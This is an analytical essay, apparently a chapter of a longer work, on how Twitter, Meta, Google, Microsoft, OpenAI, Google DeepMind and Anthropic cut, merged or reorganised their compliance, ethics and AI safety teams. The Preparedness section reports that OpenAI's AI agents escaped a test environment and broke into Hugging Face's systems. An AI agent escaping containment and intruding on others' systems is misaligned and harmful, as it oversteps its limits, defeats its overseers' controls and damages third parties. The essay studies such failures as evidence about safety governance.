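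Twitter said it had dismissed Zatko for poor leadership and performance, and called his account inaccurate. The outside evidence partly supports him. Since 2011, Twitter had been under an FTC consent order, a binding settlement in which a company agrees to do specified things, often for many years. In May 2022, before Zatko complained, Twitter agreed to a stricter order and a $150 million penalty because it had used phone numbers and email addresses that people gave for security to target advertising. This confirms that Twitter had broken its promises to the FTC, but not that Zatko was right about the servers or the board.

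### Three resignations in one night

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and dismissed about half of its 7,500 employees a week later, including nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team. The trust and safety department lost a smaller share of its staff in this first round, about 15% according to Yoel Roth, who led it.

On 9 November Twitter launched a paid version of its verification badge. That night the chief information security officer, Lea Kissner, the chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, and the chief compliance officer, Marianne Fogarty, resigned. A company lawyer warned colleagues in an internal message that engineers would now have to certify for themselves that their work complied with the FTC's order. A privacy and security expert who had left the company later testified that Twitter had introduced its paid service too quickly for the normal security and privacy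 review.

These three resignations are stronger evidence about the company than most, because they happened together and all three officers were responsible for its compliance with a legal order. An officer who stayed might have had to vouch to the regulator for products that nobody had properly reviewed. Objecting internally may not protect someone in that position. Carl Bass, the auditor who objected to Enron's accounts, later lost his licence anyway. According to the FTC (2024), the departures left nobody at Twitter responsible for interpreting its data policies and adapting them to the order.

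### Employees who used the order to refuse

The order later helped some of the employees who had stayed. In early December 2022, Musk wanted to give outside writers material for articles about Twitter's past moderation decisions. According to testimony described in the FTC's letter, he directed staff to give one of the writers "full access to everything at Twitter". Staff assigned the writer a company laptop and an internal account, and planned to add more privileges than an ordinary employee had.

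Long-serving information security employees stepped in because they feared the arrangement would expose private user information and violate the order. In the end, the writers had no direct access, and Twitter employees searched the systems for them.

This case shows how a legal duty can help staff who have lost the senior people who protected them. The security employees only had to persuade the new owner that his plan might break an order under which Twitter had paid $150 million that year, not that the plan was unwise. The order required access controls on every database of consumer information, so it closely fit this situation.

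The FTC's account comes from its chair, Lina Khan, who was defending the agency's investigation of Twitter to the hostile, Republican-led House Judiciary Committee. The committee's *Biden-Harris FTC Chair Lina Khan 'Weaponized' Agency Against Elon Musk* (2024) notes that the FTC had considered enforcement for years, but that Khan called for an immediate vote on the new order days after Musk's deal became public. It also criticizes the agency for sending the company more than a dozen letters. If the committee is right, the FTC had a political motive, which is a real danger of giving regulators this much power over a publisher. Employees could have cited the order either way.

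But the order protected personal data and did not cover hate speech or harassment. A moderator who thought a decision was dangerous had no comparable rule to cite. The order also did not keep the privacy and compliance officers in their jobs.

### The figures X gave to Australia

Twitter, which Musk renamed X in 2023, published little about its remaining safety staff. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to demand the numbers. *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, from January 2024, gives the company's answers, which compare staffing just before the takeover with staffing at the end of May 2023.

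| Staff worldwide | October 2022 | May 2023 | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | 30% |
| Engineers working on safety | 279 | 55 | 80% |
| Moderators employed directly | 107 | 51 | 52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | 12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | 78% |

The overall cut of 30% was smaller than the cut to the company as a whole, but it was uneven. X kept most of the contractors who review individual posts but lost four-fifths of the engineers who build detection tools and can change how the product works. With so few engineers, a platform can still delete a threatening post after someone reports it, but it is harder to stop the ranking system from promoting the next one. X also took 20% longer to act on reports of hateful conduct in public posts and 75% longer for direct messages.

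### Meta lets software do most of its risk reviews

Meta's privacy staff have also had the backing of a consent order. In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion settlement with Facebook over its handling of user data. The order took effect in April 2020, according to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its accounts. The Center for Digital Democracy (2025), in a letter urging the FTC to enforce the order, said it requires the company to assess the privacy and security risks of each new or modified product that uses consumer data and to document safeguards. The order also created compliance officers whom only an independent committee of directors can remove, which is stronger protection than American law gives a bank's chief risk officer.

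The reviews grew to cover dangers to children and the spread of harmful content as well as privacy. For years, human assessors had to approve an update before a product team could release it. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments, so human review would no longer be the default. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and how to address them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had taken those steps.

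Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, though the documents showed it was considering automating decisions in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people wrote the rules in advance, software applied them, and a person handled anything the rules did not cover.

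That is a reasonable way to handle routine questions. If every product has to delete a certain kind of data after 90 days, software will check the rule more reliably than a tired reviewer. It works less well when no rule covers the danger, because somebody first has to notice that the project is unusual. Under the plan NPR described, product teams would often make that judgment. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not primarily judge them on privacy.

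In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. It did not disclose the number, but Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts it at more than 100. Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told staff that automation had reduced the need for some roles. Earlier the same week, Meta had also cut 600 jobs in its AI division (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*).

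The cuts weaken the argument that automation frees experts to concentrate on hard cases. If Meta carried out 30,000 reviews a year and software took over 90% of them, the same staff could spend ten times as long on each of the remaining 3,000. Each job Meta cuts saves money but reduces that extra time.

By March 2026 Meta was openly advertising the change. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) wrote that the company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year and wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". He said that AI now looks for problems while engineers are still writing code, and that experts review the fixes it suggests. Earlier detection would be an improvement, but Protti's description of what happens by default is close to the one in NPR's report.

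The order still applies, and it requires a review but does not obviously require a person to do it. In 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order, partly by restricting Meta's ability to launch new products, but it suspended that effort in July 2025 while Meta's legal challenges continued. In April 2026 the US government asked a judge to let the FTC reopen the case. On 12 November Meta's lawyer argued that only the court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). If Meta wins, the FTC will find it harder to adapt the 2019 order to reviews done by software.

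### Did harm rise after the cuts?

The most careful study of Twitter, *X under Musk's leadership* (2025), found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher after the takeover than in the months before it, and that likes on hateful posts doubled. Hickey, Fessler, Lerman and colleagues searched English-language posts from January 2022 to June 2023 for hateful terms and used software to discard those that were not abusive. They could not determine why hate speech increased.

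But the rise began just before Musk took over, so the staff cuts cannot have started it. Musk also restored many banned accounts and changed the rules, and a fully staffed team might have had to carry out the same policies. Counting posts can also mislead, because a post that nobody sees does little harm. Twitter raised this objection, citing the software firm Sprinklr, which found that hateful posts got far fewer views than other posts containing the same slurs. But Sprinklr was working with Twitter, and its figures are hard to check. The doubling of likes also suggests that more people were seeing hateful posts.

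The evidence about Facebook's integrity tools is better than the evidence about its integrity team. Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, examined the period from November 2020 to March 2021, when the emergency ranking changes were in force. Views of news from untrustworthy sources fell by at least 24% as a share of the total. News after an election differs from news before one, so the ranking changes may not account for the whole drop. Still, integrity staff had apparently built tools that worked, and executives decided how long to use them.

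Meta's figures are useful, but they depend on what its rules prohibit. After it loosened its policies in January 2025, Meta reported that violent and graphic content on Facebook had risen from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, and that it had made far fewer mistaken removals. A count of hateful posts could fall after such a change because fewer posts break the new rules.

The same difficulty affects Meta's move to AI moderation. Language models had replaced about half of human moderation requests, and Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta says that in its tests the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees described "skeleton teams"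 and software that misses nuance, especially outside English. Moderation can improve on average while getting worse in smaller languages, and Meta's figures do not show whether that has happened.

Outsiders are less able to check on these companies than they were in 2020. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, which stopped many academic studies, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow popular posts. Courts have restored a little of this scrutiny. In August 2026 a judge approved a settlement between Meta and 29 states over harm to children. Meta is expected to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years and did not admit wrongdoing. An independent auditor, chosen jointly by Meta and the states, will check the required protections for young users and publish summaries of its reports, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement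 With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*.

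## AI ethics teams at Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2016 to 2024

Under its settlement with the states, Meta cannot dismiss the auditor by itself. The first outside reviewers of AI projects at large technology companies and the first in-house AI ethics teams had no such protection. The in-house teams looked for harm in their companies' own models, such as face-recognition software that makes more mistakes with darker skin. Between 2018 and 2023, Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta closed, cut or reorganised many of the best-known outside review groups and in-house teams.

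### Two outside panels

In 2016 the London AI lab DeepMind, which Google had bought two years earlier, set up a health unit. Its phone app, Streams, alerted staff at the Royal Free hospital in London to patients with signs of acute kidney injury. Many people worried that Google would get patients' records, so DeepMind recruited nine well-known outsiders to review the unit.

According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), the reviewers signed no non-disclosure agreements, chose their own subjects and could hire experts at DeepMind's expense. The company required only that they publish an annual report. Huppert, who chaired the panel, recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that it had a security firm examine everything from the app's code to the data centre, and published the firm's full report, which listed a handful of minor flaws. The panel also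 commissioned a legal opinion on the hospital's agreement to share patient data, and the lawyers concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law. Britain's data protection regulator later agreed about DeepMind but found that the hospital had broken the law.

The panel could embarrass DeepMind but not stop it from doing anything, and a DeepMind executive had the final say on new members. The panel complained two years in a row that the unit had not properly explained its relationship with Google.

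In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) presented the move as a way to help more patients and did not mention the panel. Research Professional News reported that the move would end the panel. Huppert writes that neither of the groups that took over the work adopted an equivalent. He also admits that the reviewers' freedom to publish had a drawback. Because they had signed no confidentiality agreements, they could not hear about plans at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and so could miss news such as a plan to move the unit into Google.

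Google announced its own panel on 26 March 2019, in Walker's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), and ended it nine days later, on 4 April, before its first meeting. One of its eight members resigned within days, according to KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. Employees objected to another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her past comments about transgender people and immigrants. Common Dreams (2019) reported that nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed a petition for her removal. In a statement carried by Axios' *Google ends controversial AI advisory board* (2019), Google said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

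The petitioners had wanted Google to change the council, not abolish it. But Google was free to abolish it because it had no legal protection like that of NASA's safety panel.

### The dispute over Google's language-model paper

Google also had an in-house Ethical AI team. Margaret Mitchell started it and led it with Timnit Gebru, who joined in 2018. Gebru was already known for a study with Joy Buolamwini, which found that commercial face-analysis software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men.

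In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. They argued that training ever-larger models uses a great deal of energy, that the models learn from too much internet text for anyone to check it properly for prejudice, and that fluent output misleads people into thinking the model understands what it writes. Google was already using a language model in its search engine.

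That November Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said the paper was submitted for internal review a day before the deadline instead of two weeks. He also said it left out research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru objected that Google would not tell her who had criticised the paper. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the reviewers had checked his papers only for sensitive information, never for how well they covered earlier research.

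Gebru set conditions for staying, including an explanation of who had reviewed the paper, and said that otherwise she would agree a leaving date. She also emailed an internal group for women in the AI division, criticising Google's record on diversity and telling colleagues to stop wasting effort on improving it. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, partly because of that email. Gebru said Google had fired her. "Dismissal" seems the better word, because she had only threatened to leave and Google chose the date. Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter of protest.

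In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her account after she used software to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. It fired her on 19 February, saying she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about Gebru's dismissal and about discrimination. Both accounts can be true, and outsiders have not seen enough evidence to judge how serious the breach was. The paper appeared that March, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

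Google kept the Ethical AI team. The day before it fired Mitchell, it put the team and several others under Marian Croak, a vice-president. That May, Croak said Google would double its staff researching responsible AI to 200. But the team had lost both its leaders, and Samy Bengio, who had managed them, had resigned in April.

In January 2024, WIRED reported that Google was splitting up its Responsible Innovation team, which checked products against the company's AI principles. That April, chief executive Sundar Pichai moved the responsible AI research teams into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to where Google built its models. Google DeepMind's responsibility team moved again in 2026.

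### Four teams in fourteen months

Twitter's machine-learning ethics team had shown that such a group could change a product. In 2021 it tested the software that cropped photographs in users' feeds and found that the software slightly favoured women over men and white people over Black people. Twitter then largely stopped using it. The team also published a finding that Twitter's ranking system amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of seven countries.

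The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news about Meta's Responsible Innovation team, the newsletter Platformer about Microsoft's team, and The Information about Meta's Responsible AI team.

| Team | What happened | Company's explanation | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation (about two dozen people) | Closed in September 2022 | It preferred teams devoted to particular issues | Meta expected most members to do similar work elsewhere in the company but did not guarantee them jobs |
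| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Nearly all dismissed in November 2022 | Company-wide cost cuts | Twitter named no successor |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society (about 30 people in 2020) | Cut to about seven in October 2022, closed in March 2023 | Product teams would do more of the work | Most of those who left in 2022 moved to other teams; the Office of Responsible AI remained |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Broken up in November 2023 | Members would still support responsible AI work across Meta | Mostly the group building generative AI products |

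Twitter cut its ethics team far more deeply than the rest of its staff. Most members of Meta's Responsible AI team kept their jobs and moved closer to the engineers. But like Facebook's election team, they lost their shared manager and had to fit in with a product group's plans.

### Persuasion in place of authority

Headlines about departures reveal little about how much influence ethics staff had while they were there. Interviews suggest that they usually had little.

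For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 "ethics owners", people who had taken on responsibility for ethics at large technology companies, either as part of their job or as a personal mission. The companies had often not decided where this work belonged. It overlapped with legal, research, policy and product design, and ethics owners might report to a technical executive, the top lawyer or the head of product.

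*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone, and eleven were volunteering time outside their official jobs. Most of their employers acted only under outside pressure, so some staff tried to create that pressure in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica found out. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the study, later led Twitter's ethics team.

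*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people focused on responsible AI, and about 40 hours of observation at talks and conferences. The ethics workers could rarely order a change, so they relied on charm, allies and careful wording. One, called Kate in the study, almost never said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. This worked with some teams and failed with others, depending on who was in them. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company.

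Relying on persuasion also made the work personally risky. Dave, another interviewee in the study, had started the ethics work at his company. He left because he expected to be the one who discovered a problem just before a launch, with nothing to protect him if he spoke up. Many interviewees cited Gebru's case as proof of the danger, and several thought it was greater for women and people from minorities.

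Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined to be interviewed, often because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviews are good evidence of how ethics staff lose arguments, but because so many people declined, they are not good evidence of how often this happens.

### Launch dates, missing numbers and new bosses

In the companies Ali and colleagues studied, product managers controlled the time and money that ethics work needed, and leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after training a model. Fixing a problem in the data might then mean retraining it, so ethics staff looked like the cause of delays.

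For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. They found that product teams planned in periods of two weeks to three months. Teams can keep postponing a repair that takes six months, even if everyone agrees that it is worth making. At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist brought in three months before a major launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

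Ethics staff also struggled to show what they had achieved, because harms that never happened cannot be counted the way new users or revenue can. James, an intern in the study by Ali and colleagues, had to find evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose his company more money than restraining it. He never saw strong enough evidence. The company did not ask for the same proof that the feature was safe, so James, like the engineers who questioned the *Challenger* launch, had the burden of proof.

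Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had far more control over measuring harm than over reducing it, because measuring it didn't interfere with anyone's goals. One team got a fairness measure built into the system its company used to test product changes, but could not make anyone act on the results.

Reorganisation hurt these workers more than it would have hurt staff with formal power. A security reviewer who must approve a launch keeps that power under a new boss, but an ethics worker who depends on knowing the right engineer has to build those relationships again. James had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects the company had already tried.

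Metcalf and colleagues add that companies learn mainly from each other's public scandals. Companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so the successes of ethics staff stay hidden from other companies too.

The staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had the most success when they could argue that a law required a change or that a flaw made the product worse for its users. The study's title refers to the narrow kind of ethics that results. An ethics team can probably get software fixed if it misunderstands some accents, because that is a quality problem. The team would probably find it harder to stop an image generator from imitating a living artist, because the product works well for its users and the artist may not be one of them.

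### Did a compliance office replace Microsoft's team?

These findings could also support closing small specialist teams. If persuasion works so badly, a company might do better with compulsory reviews, written standards and trained staff in every product group. Closing a specialist team would then be a sign that its work had become routine, as Microsoft said about security in 2014.

Newer research gives this view some support. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people working on AI in industry, published from 2019 to August 2025. In the earlier studies, individual enthusiasts tended to improvise ethics work. Since 2023, researchers have more often found dedicated jobs, compulsory checklists and internal audits. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards performance targets. In a 2025 study, 26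 people whom the researcher had first interviewed in 2020 said the field took AI ethics more seriously than before.

But more than 120 of the 161 studies also mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. That figure counts papers, not companies, and most of the papers rest on interviews. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they can see the industry well, but their employer has an interest in the findings. The two findings are compatible, since a company can have a well-organised review process and still give priority to the launch date.

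Microsoft is a good test because it already had a compliance structure, the Office of Responsible AI, which it set up in 2019 to write company-wide rules and review sensitive uses of AI. The rules had some force. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire features that were supposed to read people's emotions from their faces. Two months after closing Ethics and Society, it said that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full-time. By the end of 2023 it counted more than 400, over half of them full-time. Full-time staff therefore rose from roughly 120 to more than 200, compared with the 30 people in Ethics and Society at its peak. Microsoft decided who counted, but by its figures it was not abandoning the work.

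But Ethics and Society did a different job from the office. Former members told Platformer that product teams often could not see how the office's principles applied to them. The team showed them how, and suggested rules where none existed. In one memo it warned that Microsoft's planned image generator could harm artists by copying their styles. Platformer reported that Microsoft launched a test version without the remedies the team had proposed, but Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the memo. A compliance office, like Meta's risk-review software, has trouble with dangers that no rule covers yet.

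Microsoft's reasons for the 2022 cut fit the replacement argument only partly. John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told the team that more of its work would move into product groups, but he also said top executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he probably would not, because the pressure remained the same.

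In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without first getting approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this when the *New York Times* first asked in 2024, then confirmed it, adding that the tests were small and that the board had approved the model later. So Microsoft could also bypass its formal process when it was in a hurry. But the Ethics and Society team had no authority to stop the tests either, so keeping it at 30 people would probably not have prevented them.

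## Safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, 2020 to December 2026

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit. Like Google DeepMind and Anthropic, it is now a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable general-purpose models. The ethics teams at large technology companies mostly studied harms that people could already see, such as biased photo cropping. Safety staff at the frontier companies also work on harms that have not happened yet, such as a future model helping someone make a biological weapon or acting against the wishes of the people running it. This makes the value of their work even harder to show.

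### The departures that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy, and several senior researchers also left, and the group founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei later said the group had its own idea of how to build AI carefully, and that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's research on aligning language models (getting them to do what people intend), left separately in January 2021 and set up a non-profit research group.

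OpenAI lost some of its strongest internal advocates of caution, much as Hirschman's account of exit would predict. In Hirschman's example, though, dissatisfied parents moved their children to another school, while these researchers founded a competing company, Anthropic. It is hard to say whether that made AI safer, because a cautious competitor can develop methods that other companies copy but also gives them another reason to hurry.

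### Superalignment and the 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which had four years to find out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work.

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023, a fixed amount that would become a smaller share of the total as the company added more. If the total doubled every year, that share would fall to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received what OpenAI had promised.

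Sutskever also sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. In November 2023 he and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned after five days, following pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025). Being able to quit often gives critics some influence, but here the threat to quit protected the executive whom the board wanted to remove. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

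Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI ended the Superalignment team. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams, a change that had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Microsoft and Facebook had made the same case for embedding their security staff. But in a public post quoted in Goldman and Kahn's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024), Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained that OpenAI had not put enough computing power into controlling AI systems smarter than people.

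Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. Neither gave a figure for the team's computing power, which would have been the most direct answer. Leike's complaint deserves more weight than a general warning because it was about a resource his team needed and OpenAI could easily measure.

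Leike joined Anthropic later that month. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had taken over some of the alignment work, followed in August. Fortune (2024) names seven other researchers who had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague, estimated that the number of people working on the safety of future, much more capable systems had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

Safety staff who stayed were also under pressure. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had invited employees to the launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

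### Two small teams and a new vice-president

OpenAI made four more changes to its safety organisation over the next two years, counting one that it disputes.

| Date | Change | What happened to the people and the work |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness ended | Its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, left, and the other members joined other teams |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment ended | Its six or seven members moved to other work, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist |
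| July 2026 | Safety teams moved under a vice-president of research and safety | The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left |
| July 2026 | Preparedness team reorganised or disbanded | Senior staff took charge of separate subjects |

These teams did quite different jobs, although news reports often count them together. AGI Readiness advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. When Brundage left, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready, but also that he wanted to publish more freely and with fewer conflicts of interest. Mission Alignment mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public. A team of six or seven with that job probably had little say over launches, so its end is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats safety.

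The July 2026 move affected many more people. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), which draws on a report in Wired, says Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced it in a memo to staff. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice-president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Heidecke had overseen model alignment and the tests for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain replaced him, at first temporarily.

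Combining the two jobs can work. Naval Reactors also combines engineering with safety, but it leaves cost and schedule to other people. A vice-president of research at an AI company has to deliver better models while competitors are doing the same. If a safety test would hold up a training run, Glaese is now responsible for both the test and the run, and more senior executives may never hear about the conflict.

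### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophic harm and to design ways of containing them. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July.

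An OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets, including ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain as head of safety.

The two accounts have much in common. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI had made senior staff in existing teams responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, notes that nobody disputes this arrangement and that nobody seems to have lost a job. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to "staff cuts" but otherwise describes people taking on new responsibilities. The Italian news agency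 Adnkronos reports in *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* that the team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, stayed to concentrate on AI systems that improve themselves.

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree over whether this still amounts to a team, with its own manager and budget. OpenAI's statement referred to research leaders for the three subjects, who report to Jain, but it named only Jain and mentioned nobody below Jain in charge of Preparedness as a whole. If Scandinaro now runs only the work on self-improvement and nobody took over the rest of the job, the Financial Times was right in substance. OpenAI was right if someone below Jain still manages all three subjects with one budget, and it could settle the matter by naming that person.

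One advantage of the new arrangement is that an expert on viruses may learn more from the biologists in another team than from a colleague who studies hacking. But the most worrying scenarios often combine several abilities, such as a model that can both break into computers and improve itself. The hackers who got into Microsoft's email service in 2023 also needed two separate flaws. Jain can consider all these risks together, but is also responsible for the everyday safety of products that hundreds of millions of people use.

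Engadget reported that OpenAI called the change part of a "streamlining process" before it sold shares to the public. Altman had asked employees to spend less time on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. If that explanation is accurate, the company reorganised its work on catastrophic risk partly for commercial reasons, a few weeks after the most public failure of its safety precautions.

### Google moves its responsibility staff next to its lobbyists

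DeepMind's founders had tried for years to limit Google's control over their lab. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended talks about giving the lab a legal structure like a non-profit's, which the founders had sought because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google merged the lab with its other main AI research group in 2023, and the combined group, Google DeepMind, now builds the models behind Google's products.

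In early September 2026 Google moved about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which also handles lobbying. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some employees feared the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they worried about losing access. Helen King, the executive responsible for this work at DeepMind, gave staff assurances about access, computing power and headcount.

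Google moved its safety staff farther from research just after OpenAI had moved its own closer, and both moves drew criticism. The two complaints are compatible because a safety office needs both of the qualities Woods described: independence, which OpenAI's change threatened, and involvement, which Google's threatened.

Google's staff gained some distance from the managers who build and release models, but their new organisation has to persuade governments to regulate Google lightly. A finding that a new model is dangerous could be awkward for colleagues telling lawmakers that the company has the risks under control. Facebook's policy staff, who also had to keep governments friendly, reportedly held up proposals from its integrity teams.

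King's assurances address the right subjects, especially access. A tester who sees a model two months before release can ask for changes to its training, but two days leaves time for little more than writing the report. However, such assurances last only as long as the executive who gave them continues to support them. Google moved its responsible AI researchers into DeepMind in April 2024 to bring them closer to the models, and less than two and a half years later it decided that a different group should be further from them.

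### Anthropic's critics

Anthropic attracted many of the researchers who left OpenAI, and for several years it had few public resignations of this kind. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, the head of its Safeguards Research team, left with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he wrote that he had often seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but did not say why he was leaving. Tech Brew (2026) reports that he planned to study poetry.

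The same month, Anthropic withdrew a promise that had worked as a kind of stop authority. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, had committed it to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic's argument for the change concerned what happens when one developer pauses and the others continue. This is a serious argument, since a pause by the most careful company could leave a less careful one in the lead. But Anthropic must have known about its competitors when it made the promise. Nothing in Sharma's letter indicates whether the change had anything to do with his departure.

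Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September. Nolan (2026) describes his reasons in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had absorbed it but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

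Coxon trained models, so his resignation did not reduce Anthropic's safety staff. It was unusual because two people who led safety work at the company publicly agreed with part of what he said. Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers could only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour. He added that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible rivals.

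Hubinger and Marks both supported Coxon's description of the danger, which is separate from his claim that the company was acting irresponsibly. Someone can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still think that working on safety at Anthropic is the best way to reduce that danger. Their posts are still valuable evidence, because they knew the research well and had an obvious reason to keep quiet while their employer prepared to sell shares to the public. The posts also suggest that Anthropic staff could criticise the company openly and expect to keep their jobs, whereas NASA engineers who disagreed had fallen silent in front of their own managers.

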